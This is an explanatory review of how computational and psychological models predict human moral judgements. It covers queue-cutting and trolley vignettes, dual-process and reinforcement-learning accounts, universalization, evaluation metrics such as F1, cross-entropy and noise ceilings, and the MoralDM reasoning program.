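# Can learned models reproduce human moral judgement, and what architecture does it take?

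## The question and how success is measured

Computational models of moral judgement are programs that take a description of an act and predict how people will evaluate it. A moral judgement here is a person's evaluation of an act or agent as wrong, permissible, good or blameworthy. A verdict is the label or rating that a person or model gives to one case. Psychologists build these models to test theories of how the mind reaches moral judgements, and AI researchers build them because a system that works among people has to anticipate what they will find acceptable.

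In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) report people's judgements of short written cases, which researchers call vignettes. In one, a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar walks into a deli where there is a queue. Of 86 people, 76 (88.37%) said it was OK for the customer to order without waiting. Only 4 of 86 (4.65%) said it was OK for a traveller at an airport to skip to the front when their flight leaves in three hours.

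Both people would break the same rule, and the question listed no exceptions. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, collected verdicts from 301 people on 25 queue vignettes and found that support for cutting in rose gradually from case to case. If participants had applied a flat rule against cutting in, they would have refused every case. A refined rule that lets people cut in only if they don't want the main thing the queue is for would have split the cases cleanly in two. Under that rule, participants would also have refused the diabetic customer, who wants to buy food like everybody else.

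Jin and colleagues suggested that modelling human reasoning "might be necessary" to predict answers like these. The usual practice at the time was to train a network on a very large number of human verdicts, and they expected such networks to struggle with completely new cases. They were writing about the language models of 2022, so that expectation needs to be checked against later ones. Researchers still disagree about whether good prediction requires a model of several interacting mental processes or only a flexible learner with enough examples.

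### Judgement, behaviour, preference and truth

A program that predicts moral verdicts well could still act badly, just as a person who thinks queue-jumping is wrong may still do it when late for a train. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar divide ethical competence into the ability to understand moral concepts and reasons and the ability to act on that understanding. They point out that in language models, the understanding does not predict the behaviour.

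Moral judgement is harder to separate from preference. Awad and colleagues follow the economist Amartya Sen in treating moral judgements as a kind of preference. On this view, one decision is more acceptable than another if people prefer its effects on others according to their moral values. But most preferences have nothing to do with morality, and a record of choices can contain less information than a verdict. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, asked 70,000 volunteers what a man should do about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. Averaged over countries, 81% said he should divert it onto a track where it kills one person, and 51% said he should push a large man into its path. Choosing the diversion ranks it above leaving the switch alone, but doesn't show whether the volunteer thinks leaving it alone would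 be wrong or merely second best.

Predicting people's moral judgements does not settle what is right. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) place *Scruples* in descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge, as opposed to prescriptive theories of what they ought to judge. Snoswell and colleagues object to treating pooled verdicts as "ground truth" because reasonable people disagree on hard cases and different ways of pooling their votes give different answers. That is a serious objection to using a majority vote to certify a machine as a moral adviser, but it does not affect the descriptive claim that 76 of 86 people said yes.

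It matters whose judgements the model is meant to reproduce. The queue verdicts come from US residents. In the boxcar study, the cases had the same order of acceptability in every country, but the levels of support varied a good deal between countries. The volunteers in that study also tended to be young, male and college-educated.

### Three senses of "architecture"

An architecture is how a mind or model divides into parts and how those parts pass information to each other. Writers on moral judgement use the word for three different things, which are easy to confuse.

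Awad and colleagues start from dual-process theory, which holds that fast rule-following and slow deliberation both contribute to moral judgement. They divide slow deliberation into thinking about outcomes and thinking about what everyone could agree to. In this account of the mind's architecture, each of these would be a subsystem, meaning a distinct process that has its own inputs and way of computing and interacts with the others. Only experiments on people can establish whether the mind is divided this way.

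A designer can also build parts into a model. In the model that Awad and colleagues propose, some variables hold the facts of the case, such as the location and the reason for cutting in. Others hold evaluations, such as how much worse off the first person in line would be, or what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in. A last variable holds the verdict. This is an explicit model, one whose variables and rules a researcher chose and gave a stated meaning. An end-to-end model has no such parts and learns the whole step from description to verdict. (Engineers do lay out the layers of an end-to-end network and call the layout its architecture, but they give no layer the job of estimating harm.)

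A network also forms structure during training. For example, some of its internal activity may come to track harm and some may come to track intention, although nobody planned for either. Researchers have to take measurements inside the trained network to find this structure, because they can't identify it from the network's design.

A program with two processes may predict people's moral judgements well even if people don't use those processes, and a network designed without separate parts may develop some that resemble the mind's.

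### Could a learner copy the mapping without the parts?

Suppose the mind does have several parts. Someone reads about the diabetic customer. One process brings up the rule against cutting in, another weighs the customer's need against a short delay, and a further step combines the results. Write x for the description, r(x) and o(x) for the outputs of the two processes, and g for the way they combine. The verdict is then

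v = g(r(x), o(x)).

But the whole right-hand side is a function of x. Jin and colleagues define their prediction task similarly, as taking a rule and a vignette and returning a 1 or a 0 for "permissible". Given enough descriptions paired with verdicts, a learner flexible enough to fit any such function could reproduce the verdicts without containing anything that corresponds to r or o.

This seems right as a claim about what is possible, provided that the description includes whatever people's answers depend on. It leaves open how many examples are "enough", and the reply begins with that question.

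If a verdict depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether anyone gets hurt or whether the person has already waited, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases. A model with no built-in assumption about how the facts combine needs examples from across all of these cases. If a designer assumes that each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount, the model has only eleven numbers to estimate, one per fact and a starting value. But if that assumption is false, for example because having waited counts only when nobody gets hurt, the additive model will keep making the same mistake however much data it gets, and the flexible model will eventually become more accurate. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) compared models with more and less structure on the answers of 4 to 128 people. The model that combined individual moral principles with a group hierarchy improved consistently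 as the number of people grew.

Separate components may also matter when a model faces unfamiliar cases. Jin and colleagues tested several rules, including one they invented, in which a summer camp bans "cannonballing" into the pool because the noise distracts children in the art tent. People had no earlier verdicts on that rule to draw on, yet 70% accepted a cannonball from a child under attack by a bee. A model with a component that represents the rule's purpose has a way to reach the same answer. But explicit structure doesn't guarantee success. Awad and colleagues expect hand-written rules to fail on edge cases that the rules are too general to handle, and systems trained on examples to fail on exceptions that differ dramatically from anything in the training set. It is also harder now to know which cases are unfamiliar to a model. Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of the 69 papers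 they surveyed used fixed sets of cases, and they warn that newer language models may have trained on the published ones.

A network may predict that most people will let the diabetic customer through without helping a psychologist tell whether the medical need or the short delay made the difference. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) write in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* that more predictive power does not always bring more understanding. Sometimes researchers can have both. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) describes an explicit model of moral choices that was improved with the help of a neural network. The final model was about as accurate as the network and entirely interpretable.

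### Some terms from machine learning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training changes the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors on examples. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from the surrounding or preceding text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "large language model" broadly, for any large transformer (the standard design today) that processes language, computer code, images or similar material.

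Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the network learns from an enormous body of general text without being trained for a particular task. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples for one task, such as a few thousand anecdotes with a verdict on each. A prompt is the text someone gives a trained model to respond to. It affects the output but does not change the weights.

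A held-out test scores a model on cases kept out of its training, because a model can do well on cases it has already seen by storing the answers. Lourie and colleagues gathered 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used 27,766 for training, 2,500 for tuning and 2,500 for the final test. What a test can show depends on which cases are held out. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* uses each person's first eight judgements for training and the other five for testing. This measures how well a model predicts more answers from someone it already has data on, but a model that passes could still fail on a new kind of case.

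### Scoring the match

Studies of language models mostly score verdicts. Of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, all but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard such as crowd answers. This comparison measures agreement, not moral competence, which is giving appropriate verdicts because of the morally relevant considerations. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), models often matched the human majority while citing different grounds. Seven papers in the survey used a Moral Turing Test, in which people compare a machine's moral answers with a person's without knowing which is which. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes one in which people rated GPT-4's evaluations as more rational and trustworthy than human ones but could still recognise them as a machine's, so the high ratings did not show that GPT-4 matched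 human judgement.

**Accuracy** is the share of cases in which the model's label matches the people's label. It can overstate a model's ability when one label is common. Jin and colleagues use 54 vignettes about damaging a neighbour's property, and people on the whole accepted the damage in only 11 of them. A program that always answers "not permissible" would score 43 out of 54, or 80%. Many papers therefore report F1, which combines precision (the share of cases the model labels permissible that people also call permissible) with recall (the share of cases people call permissible that the model also labels permissible). The program that always answers "not permissible" has a recall of zero. Labels also omit the level of support, so 88% for the diabetic customer and 70% for the child with the bee both become "permissible".

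**Correlation**, which suits ratings, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. **Mean absolute error** is the average distance between the model's ratings and people's. A model can do well on the first and badly on the second if it puts acts in the right order but exaggerates the ratings. If people rate five acts −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a model rates them −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1. But the distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the mean absolute error is 6/5 = 1.2, on ratings where people's answers span only four points.

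MINT Lab's overview of the field, *Language Model Moral Competence*, cites a test on self-driving-car dilemmas in which GPT-4, now an old model, showed preferences with a strength above 0.9 where people's were about 0.6. Correlation can miss such differences in strength, so it should be reported with an error figure. For example, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's over 464 scenarios, which does not show how far apart the ratings were. The choice of scenarios also matters, because a high correlation is much easier to reach when they range from murder to helping a neighbour than when they all involve jumping a queue.

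**Cross-entropy** scores predicted probabilities, and lower is better. For one case it is −Σ pⱼ ln qⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of people who chose label j and qⱼ is the probability the model gave it. If people split 70 to 30, a model that predicts 70 to 30 scores 0.61, which is the lowest possible score for this split. A model that predicts an even split scores 0.69, and one that predicts 99 to 1 scores 1.39. The last model favours the majority label but scores worst because it gave only 1% probability to the label that 30% of people chose.

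The **noise ceiling** is the best score any model could reach, given how much people disagree with each other and change their own answers. If 70% of people call each act in a set permissible, a model given only the descriptions can predict at most 70% of individual answers, which it does by always guessing "permissible". The ceiling depends on what the model predicts and what information it has. The same model could predict the majority verdict perfectly, and a model also given the identity of the person answering might exceed 70% on individual answers.

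Real data don't include the true percentages, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling. Lourie and colleagues imagine a predictor that is given, for every anecdote, the probability that a random member of the community would choose each of five labels, but not the votes actually cast. They treat the votes as draws from those unknown probabilities, estimate from the whole collection how the probabilities vary, and calculate the predictor's expected score. On their test anecdotes its cross-entropy is 0.742, where lower is better. Spreading probability evenly over the five labels scores 1.609, and the best network they fine-tuned, using 2020 technology, scored 1.030. Comparing that network's score with zero instead of 0.742 makes it look much further from success than it was. The imaginary predictor also has a higher F1 than individual humans, 0.707 against 0.490, because one person's opinion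 is a poor guide to how a whole forum will vote.

A simpler method uses the observed shares as the benchmark. If 90% of participants chose to swerve in a dilemma, the benchmark predicts 90%. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* does this and notes that the benchmark, unlike the models compared with it, was not tested on held-out data. When each dilemma has only a few answers, such a benchmark sets the ceiling too high because it also fits chance variation in who answered.

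## The parts psychologists find in human moral judgement

Most of the evidence that moral judgement has parts comes from pairs of cases with the same outcome but different verdicts. The best-known pair is from the 42-country study, though psychologists usually describe it with a trolley instead of a boxcar. They call the version with the diversion the switch case and the other the push case. In both, one person dies and five live, but many more volunteers accepted the switch than the push. People who only counted deaths would judge the two cases alike. Psychologists disagree about what else people take into account, and about whether doing so requires a separate mental process.

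### Greene's two processes

In the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, an automatic emotional response competes with a slower, controlled calculation. Psychologists call accepting one death to save five "utilitarian" and refusing to do so "deontological", after two families of ethical theory, although people can give either answer without holding any theory. Greene (2009), in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, attributes deontological answers to the emotional response and utilitarian answers to the calculation.

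*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) applies this to the trolley problem. The calculation favours saving five in both cases. The emotional response is an aversion to harming someone up close, so only the push case triggers it. This explains why people judge the two cases differently. It also explains why the push case feels harder, because the two processes conflict only in that case. Cushman also cites studies of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that seems to bring emotion into decisions. These patients gave fewer deontological answers than other people, but only in push-type cases.

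If the calculation takes effort, then getting people to reflect should produce more utilitarian answers. Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested this in 2012 with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Participants who did the puzzles before reading moral dilemmas gave more utilitarian answers than those who did them afterwards. But the result has replicated poorly. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed replications. A student report, *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, mentions another failure and one success, by Paxton's own group using a different dilemma.

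Other researchers have instead interfered with deliberation, for example by giving people a memory task or a time limit. Rehren (2024) pooled these experiments in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* and found no significant effect on verdicts, even in the high-conflict dilemmas that should suit the theory best. Some of the experiments, covering 2,577 people, measured aversion to harm and concern for outcomes separately, rather than treating more of one as less of the other. These showed no significant effect either.

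Comparisons between people give the theory more support. Across the eight studies in Patil (2021), people with better reasoning ability tended to prefer utilitarian solutions, and reasoning ability was unrelated to how much people cared about harm. Greene would expect this, but good reasoners may differ from other people in many ways, so the correlation doesn't establish that reasoning produced their answers. By 2009 Greene had accepted that a reanalysis overturned his interpretation of his original reaction-time data, though he still defended the theory on other grounds.

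### Cushman's values of actions and outcomes

Cushman agrees that there are two processes but thinks "emotion against reason" describes them badly, because both handle information and both attach value to something. Knowing that five is more than one gives nobody a reason to pull a switch unless they also care how many people die, and an aversion to pushing depends on some process that recognises a push. Cushman instead distinguishes the processes by whether they attach value to outcomes, such as a broken nose, or to actions, such as hitting.

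He takes the mechanics from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards and punishments. A model-based learner stores a map of what each action leads to. It looks ahead along the map and picks the action with the best expected outcome. A model-free learner has no map. It stores one number for each action in each situation and corrects the number after every experience:

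new value = old value + α × (reward − old value),

where α sets how large the correction is. In Cushman's example, an action with a stored value of 1.3 brings a reward of 2.0, and the stored value rises to 1.5 (so α is about 0.29). Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, describe the trade-off: looking up a stored number takes little computation, but the number is sometimes wrong.

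Rats show signs of both kinds of learning. Under some conditions, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food will keep pressing it after eating its fill. The action has kept its value even though the rat no longer wants the food. Under other conditions, the rat stops. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) reports both influences in human choices on a multistep decision task that did not involve morality.

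On Cushman's account, most people have pushed someone in a playground or watched a shove in a film, and pain or punishment usually followed. Flipping switches has no such history. The model-free system therefore produces an aversion to the push and hardly any to the switch, while the model-based system compares one death with five in both cases.

Cushman gives no formula for combining the two values. Researchers who study choice often use a weighted sum, which here would be

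value = w × outcome value + (1 − w) × action value,

where w is between 0 and 1 and sets how much the outcome counts. The numbers that follow are invented. Saving five people at the cost of one is worth +4 in both cases. Pushing a man has an action value of −10, and pulling a switch has an action value of −1. With w = 0.5:

push: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−10) = −3

switch: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = +1.5

This person rejects the push and accepts the switch. A person accepts the switch when w is above 0.2, and accepts the push as well when w is above 10/14, or about 0.71. No value of w makes a person accept the push and reject the switch, which matches the order of acceptability in all 42 countries. This match is only weak evidence for Cushman's theory, because any theory in which pushing is wrong in some additional way predicts the same order.

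The account also covers cases with no pushing. People judge harm more severely when it is a means to a goal than when it is a side effect, and according to Cushman this explains roughly half of the gap between push and switch. He suggests that the model-free system also stores values for mental steps such as adopting a subgoal. To use a man's body to stop the trolley, the bystander must adopt the subgoal "harm a person", which has usually turned out badly. In the switch case, the subgoal is only "divert the trolley".

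People also judge killing with poison worse than withholding an antidote. The model-free system stores values mainly for actions, so failing to act triggers no strong negative value, and people have to work out what is wrong with it from its consequences. This fits a brain-imaging study that Cushman cites, in which activity in regions involved in deliberate control increased with how strongly people condemned harmful omissions but showed no such relationship for harmful actions.

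Cushman and others tested this more directly in 2012 by having participants perform acts that looked violent but hurt nobody, such as shooting a person with a fake gun or hitting a plastic doll against a table. Participants' blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar movements that didn't look violent. They didn't expect anyone to get hurt, so an expected bad outcome can't explain the reaction. A later series of studies connects this kind of aversion to moral verdicts. Participants rated how upset they would feel about, for example, stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and these ratings strongly predicted deontological verdicts on other people's conduct, even when two years separated the tasks. Ratings of how upsetting it would be to see someone get hurt predicted the verdicts weakly or not at all.

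In *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, Ayars (2016) raises three problems for Cushman's account. First, experience makes people averse to many actions that they don't consider wrong, so a moral verdict must require more than a negative action value. Second, if learned values produce moral verdicts, people with different histories of reward and punishment should reach different verdicts on the same case, and Ayars finds little evidence that they do. Third, the account needs unsupported assumptions to explain why intentions matter to moral judgement. The second problem seems the most damaging, because the prediction about learning histories distinguishes Cushman's account from theories with built-in rules.

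Cushman accepts that learning can't explain everything. Aversion to sibling incest, for instance, seems to be partly innate. He also points out that people apply some rules about actions deliberately, such as a ban on eating pork, so the distinction between actions and outcomes doesn't exactly match the distinction between automatic and controlled thought.

### Mikhail's moral grammar

The philosopher and legal scholar John Mikhail compares moral judgement to grammar. Speakers can recognise an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks, and Noam Chomsky explained this with a system of unconscious rules. Mikhail proposes a similar system for judging acts. Kürthy (2019) defends this approach in *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty* and describes the system as a mechanism that takes a representation of an action, applies a set of principles to it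 and produces a moral judgement.

In the push case, the system would first put the events in order: the shove, the collision, the trolley stopping. It would then work out which event caused which, mark the man's death as a harm, and arrange the events by the bystander's goals, which makes the collision a means of stopping the trolley. Finally, it would apply the rules. One prohibits battery and killing. Another, the principle of double effect, allows a harmful side effect if the good outweighs it and no less harmful option exists. These rules permit flipping the switch but not the push, because the collision in the push case is a means and not a side effect.

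Greene's theory leaves much of this work unexplained. An alarm that goes off at pushing has to identify a push, and telling a means from a side effect takes a fairly detailed representation of the act. Cushman makes this point and uses a diagram of goals and causes based on Mikhail's. Mikhail thinks the mind then applies rules to this representation, while Cushman thinks it looks up learned values.

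Most trolley results fit both a shared moral grammar and learned values. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) tested people in Eastern, Southern and Western countries. In every cultural cluster, verdicts depended on personal force, meaning whether the agent used bodily strength against the victim. A shared moral grammar could produce this, but so could learning, because adults everywhere presumably scold children for pushing. Cushman suggests a test that better separates the two explanations. If learned values matter, people should judge it worse to push someone with the hands, a typical way to do harm, than with the buttocks, even when the contact and force are equal. A moral grammar's rule against battery gives no obvious reason for a difference.

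Supporters of moral grammar also argue from productivity, which is people's ability to judge endlessly many new cases. Kürthy uses a modified version of the argument to conclude that an explanation must appeal to abstract principles. People certainly can't be relying on a list of stored verdicts. But a trained network also returns verdicts on cases that weren't in its training data, without anyone giving it a rule, so productivity alone doesn't establish that the mind contains explicit rules.

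### Inferring intentions

Both Mikhail's rules and Cushman's subgoals depend on knowing what the agent was trying to do. The psychologist Liane Young, with Cushman and others, studied how people use this information by giving them stories that varied the agent's belief and the outcome separately. In one story, Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee. In some versions she believes the powder is sugar and in others she believes it is poison, and the friend either lives or dies. People generally judge Grace more harshly when she believes the powder is poison but the friend survives than when she believes it is sugar but the friend dies. A model that used only the outcome would rank these two cases in the opposite order.

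Inferring intentions is a good candidate for a separate subsystem, because it has its own inputs (what the agent did, saw and knew) and its output is not yet a verdict. In a small 2010 experiment, Young's group tried to interfere with it by applying magnetic pulses to the right temporoparietal junction, a brain area involved in thinking about other people's beliefs. Participants then judged failed attempts at harm more leniently.

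How much intention matters depends on what people are asked to judge. Cushman found in 2008 that people judge wrongness mainly by what the agent believed and wanted, while their judgements of blame and punishment depend more on the harm the agent caused. A model fitted to judgements of wrongness may therefore predict judgements of blame badly.

Intentions also complicate the division between a fast process that responds to acts and a slow one that weighs consequences. Greene's theory implies that a distracted person should pay less attention to outcomes in a trolley case. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) cites research in which distracted adults judged more like young children, giving more weight to outcomes and less to intentions. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, since comparing death tolls is a different task from excusing an accident, but they do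 mean that slow thinking can't favour outcomes in every kind of moral judgement.

### What if everyone felt free to do it?

People who condemn picking flowers in a public park ask what would happen if everyone did it, though they don't usually think one missing flower hurts anybody. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) turned this question into a model in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* and tested the model on problems where an act is harmless until too many people do it.

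Taken literally, the question would make it wrong to become a dentist, because a society consisting only of dentists would collapse. The model therefore asks what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it. It compares two imagined worlds, one in which nobody acts and one in which everybody who wants to act does so. If n is the number who want to, and U gives everyone's combined welfare for a given number of people acting, then

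P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp[τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β]).

τ sets how strongly welfare affects the verdict, and β sets how lenient people are when the two worlds are equally good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that τ = 1 and β = −1. If general permission leaves welfare unchanged, the probability of "acceptable" is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If general permission lowers welfare by 2, the probability is 1/(1 + e), or 27%.

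Participants read about John, one of 20 holidaymakers fishing in a lake. A new hook would let him catch far more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out by the end of summer. In one version nobody else wants the hook, while in the other all the others want it but have decided against it because they worry about the fish. In both versions John knows that nobody else will use the hook and that no rule forbids it. The researchers wrote similar stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams, and analysed 608 people's answers together. John's act was acceptable to 76% of people when nobody else was interested, compared with 44% when everybody was.

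John's act has the same actual consequences in both versions, so a model that considers only those consequences predicts no difference in judgement. A model that checks for a rule also predicts none. But participants might have inferred from the others' restraint that the group disapproved of the hook. A second experiment, with 250 people, showed that this couldn't be the whole explanation. All the others wanted the hook but refused it out of commitment to traditional fishing, and the researchers varied only whether heavy use would destroy the fish. When it would not, 93% of participants accepted John's act, compared with 51% when it would.

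Another experiment gave each participant six versions with different numbers of interested people. The danger zone was four to seven users for some participants and ten to thirteen for others. Across the six versions, 55% of participants always accepted John's act and 18% always rejected it. The other 27% changed their verdicts with the number of interested people, and their approval fell mostly where that number passed the danger point. A single setting of τ and β fitted this group's verdicts well for both danger zones, and the fit improved when Levine and colleagues replaced the idealised welfare curve with other participants' estimates of how bad things would get.

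So universalization explains a shift in the average that a minority of participants produced. The results also exclude many participants who failed comprehension questions, including half of the 700 recruited for the six-version experiment, so the 27% may not hold for people in general. Still, the design separates universalization from rival explanations much better than the trolley cases separate theirs. Children aged four to eleven showed a weaker form of the pattern with a story about taking stones from a path. Of those who heard both versions of the story, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 gave the answers that universalization predicts, and 11 gave the reverse.

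### Choosing a method by its cost

Sydney Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Cushman proposed a theory, resource-rational contractualism, to explain what determines whether people follow a rule, weigh outcomes or universalize. In contractualist ethics, an act is acceptable if it fits an agreement that the people affected would make under fair conditions. Working out such an agreement takes time and information, so according to the theory people use approximations that require less of both, and switch between them as the situation requires.

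*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI and describes the options. Bringing everyone together to negotiate takes the most effort. Imagining the negotiation, which is called virtual bargaining, takes less. Universalizing takes less still, because it replaces the individual bargainers with one question about a general policy. Following an existing rule takes the least, because the rule stores the result of earlier bargaining.

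They also give one possible formula that an artificial agent could use to choose a method. It multiplies together the benefits that the method's solution would bring to each person, then subtracts a penalty for using the method. Multiplying favours solutions from which everybody gains, because a single benefit of zero makes the whole product zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two neighbours disagree about noise. A standing rule gives them benefits of 2 and 5 and has a penalty of 1, so it scores 2 × 5 − 1 = 9. Imagining a negotiation finds a better compromise, with benefits of 3 and 4, but has a penalty of 5, so it scores 3 × 4 − 5 = 7, and the agent would use the rule. If the dispute matters twice as much and all the benefits double, the rule scores 4 × 10 − 1 = 39 and imagining a negotiation scores 6 × 8 − 5 = 43, so the agent would imagine the negotiation instead.

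The theory can explain the queue verdicts. A rule against cutting in settles most cases with little effort, while a diabetic customer in urgent need gives people a reason to consider what everyone in line would agree to. But the lake experiment shows only that people use different methods, not that they choose them by weighing effort against accuracy, as the theory claims. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues left open how people select a method and whether the same person uses different ones at different times. To test the theory, researchers would need to vary the stakes and the effort involved and see whether people change method as predicted.

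### The case for fewer parts

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein think that people judge every act by comparing it with a single template, in which an agent intentionally causes harm to a vulnerable victim. The closer the match, the worse the act seems. Their theory, called dyadic morality, would explain many of the findings above without an extra process. An attempted poisoning matches the template on intention, an omission has a weaker causal link to the harm, and a push makes the link between agent and victim especially clear.

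Harmless wrongs are the obvious difficulty for the view that moral judgement depends on perceived harm. Many people condemn consensual sex between adult siblings even when the story rules out any harm. Gray and Schein reply that people perceive harm anyway. They report that people under time pressure see more victims in such acts, which suggests that the perception isn't a later justification. Cushman argues instead that people disapprove of the action itself and then search for a harm to justify it, and that they often still disapprove after accepting that there was none. A verdict of "wrong" fits both explanations, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to change how much harm people perceive without changing the act, and see whether the verdicts change.

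The lake case is harder to explain with Gray and Schein's harm template. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues checked that participants accepted that John's hook would do no damage. When they asked a separate group why using it was wrong, 86% found "what if everyone did that" a convincing explanation, and 25% found harm convincing. Gray and Schein could count imagined harm as harm, but people would still need a way to imagine everyone using the hook, which is the process Levine's group describes.

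The philosopher Peter Railton argues that moral judgement comes from general learning rather than a general template. On his view, people build models of how the world works and what is good or bad in it, including what kind of person would do a certain thing, and use them for moral questions as for everything else. His evidence includes new trolley variants, such as one in which the bystander beckons a man onto the track instead of pushing him. If people object to beckoning as they do to pushing, physical force can't fully explain their objection. But McHugh, Francis and colleagues, in *To beckon or not to beckon*, found a confound in the variants and concluded from a pilot study that it had probably influenced Railton's results.

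Shaun Nichols, also a philosopher, accepts that moral judgement uses rules but explains them with ordinary statistical learning. Suppose a child is working out whether a rule forbids only doing a certain harm or also allowing it to happen. With invented numbers, the narrow rule covers 10 kinds of behaviour, and the broad rule covers those 10 and 10 more. The child sees adults condemn three examples, all cases of doing. If the examples are a random sample of what the rule forbids, their probability is (1/10)³ under the narrow rule and (1/20)³ under the broad rule, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1. The child learns to treat actions as worse than omissions without needing either an innate principle or a system that attaches value only to actions.

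Nichols's learner explains the verdicts on poison and antidote as well as Cushman's does, but retraining might distinguish them. If adults started to punish omissions as well, Nichols's learner should drop the narrow rule after a few clear examples, because no omission would ever be condemned under that rule. Cushman's stored values would change more slowly, through repeated experience, unless instruction altered them directly. Cushman accepts that instruction can do this, which makes the prediction harder to test.

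Studies of brain damage and brain stimulation add to what verdicts alone show about how many parts moral judgement has. If one general process produced every moral judgement, damage to it should affect all kinds of cases. But the patients with prefrontal damage changed their answers only in push-type cases, and magnetic stimulation mainly affected verdicts that depended on beliefs. Railton could reply that a general learner also has components, such as emotion and reasoning about other minds, and that neither result points to a component used only for morality. He would then have to give up the idea of a single undivided process, but could still claim that the parts are not specifically moral.

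## Simulations built from several interacting subsystems

If moral judgement comes from several interacting processes, researchers should be able to program each one separately, connect them and compare the combined program's verdicts with people's. Some researchers have built such programs specifically for moral dilemmas. Others have added moral judgement to a cognitive architecture, a general framework for simulating a whole mind, including perception, memory, motives and action.

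### MoralDM, step by step

MoralDM is a program from Northwestern University that reproduces people's choices in moral dilemmas. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) explain it in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* with a case from an earlier psychology study. A convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second, larger camp instead would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to redirect the convoy.

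An experimenter first rewrites the story in simplified English so that the program can process it. Parsing software then turns each sentence into statements in formal logic, using a store of 1.2 million facts about everyday objects, people and events. *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes this step as only partly automatic, because the software displays the possible readings of a sentence and the experimenter chooses which to keep. The result is a choice between two options, giving the order and doing nothing, each linked to its consequences.

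MoralDM then uses fixed rules to check for a protected value, which is something people refuse to trade away no matter what they would gain. Psychologists had found that people pay less attention to quantities when such a value is at stake. MoralDM stores a list of protected values for a particular culture, and it finds one in the convoy case because the order would cause people to die.

The next module compares quantities. It counts each life saved as +1 and each death as −1, so giving the order is worth 1,000 − 100 = 900, and the program gives doing nothing a value of −900. It then classes the two values as almost equal, one greater than the other, or orders of magnitude apart. A number k, between 0 and 1, sets how coarse the comparison is. A protected value raises k, so larger differences can count as almost equal. In the convoy case k goes from 0 to 1, and the program treats the options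 as almost equal.

The published formula doesn't give this result. It defines two numbers as almost equal if the gap between them is at most k times the larger absolute value. For 900 and −900 with k = 1, the limit is 900 but the gap is 1,800. Presumably the program computed something slightly different from the published formula.

Two modules then work on the decision in parallel. One applies rules:

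- If there is no protected value, choose the option with the higher total.
- If there is a protected value and the totals are not orders of magnitude apart, choose the option that respects the value.
- If there is a protected value but the totals are orders of magnitude apart, choose the higher total after all.

For the convoy, the rules select doing nothing.

The other module looks for analogies. It compares the new case with every dilemma the program has already solved, and gives more weight to matching structure (what causes what) than to surface details. In one solved case, the program chose not to move road safety money that saves 50 lives a year in one area but could save 200 in another. Moving the money corresponds to redirecting the convoy, so the analogy also supports doing nothing. MoralDM accepts an analogy only if the cases are similar enough and their totals are related in the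 same way, and it picks the option that most of the accepted analogies support. If the two modules disagree, the program uses the rule module's answer. If only one module has an answer, the program uses that one.

### How well MoralDM matched people

Dehghani and colleagues counted a decision as correct if it matched the choice participants favoured in the original study. MoralDM was correct on all 8 dilemmas in their first test and on 11 of 12 in their second. In *MoralDM*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) report that the system was correct on 15 of 16 dilemmas in a slightly different selection.

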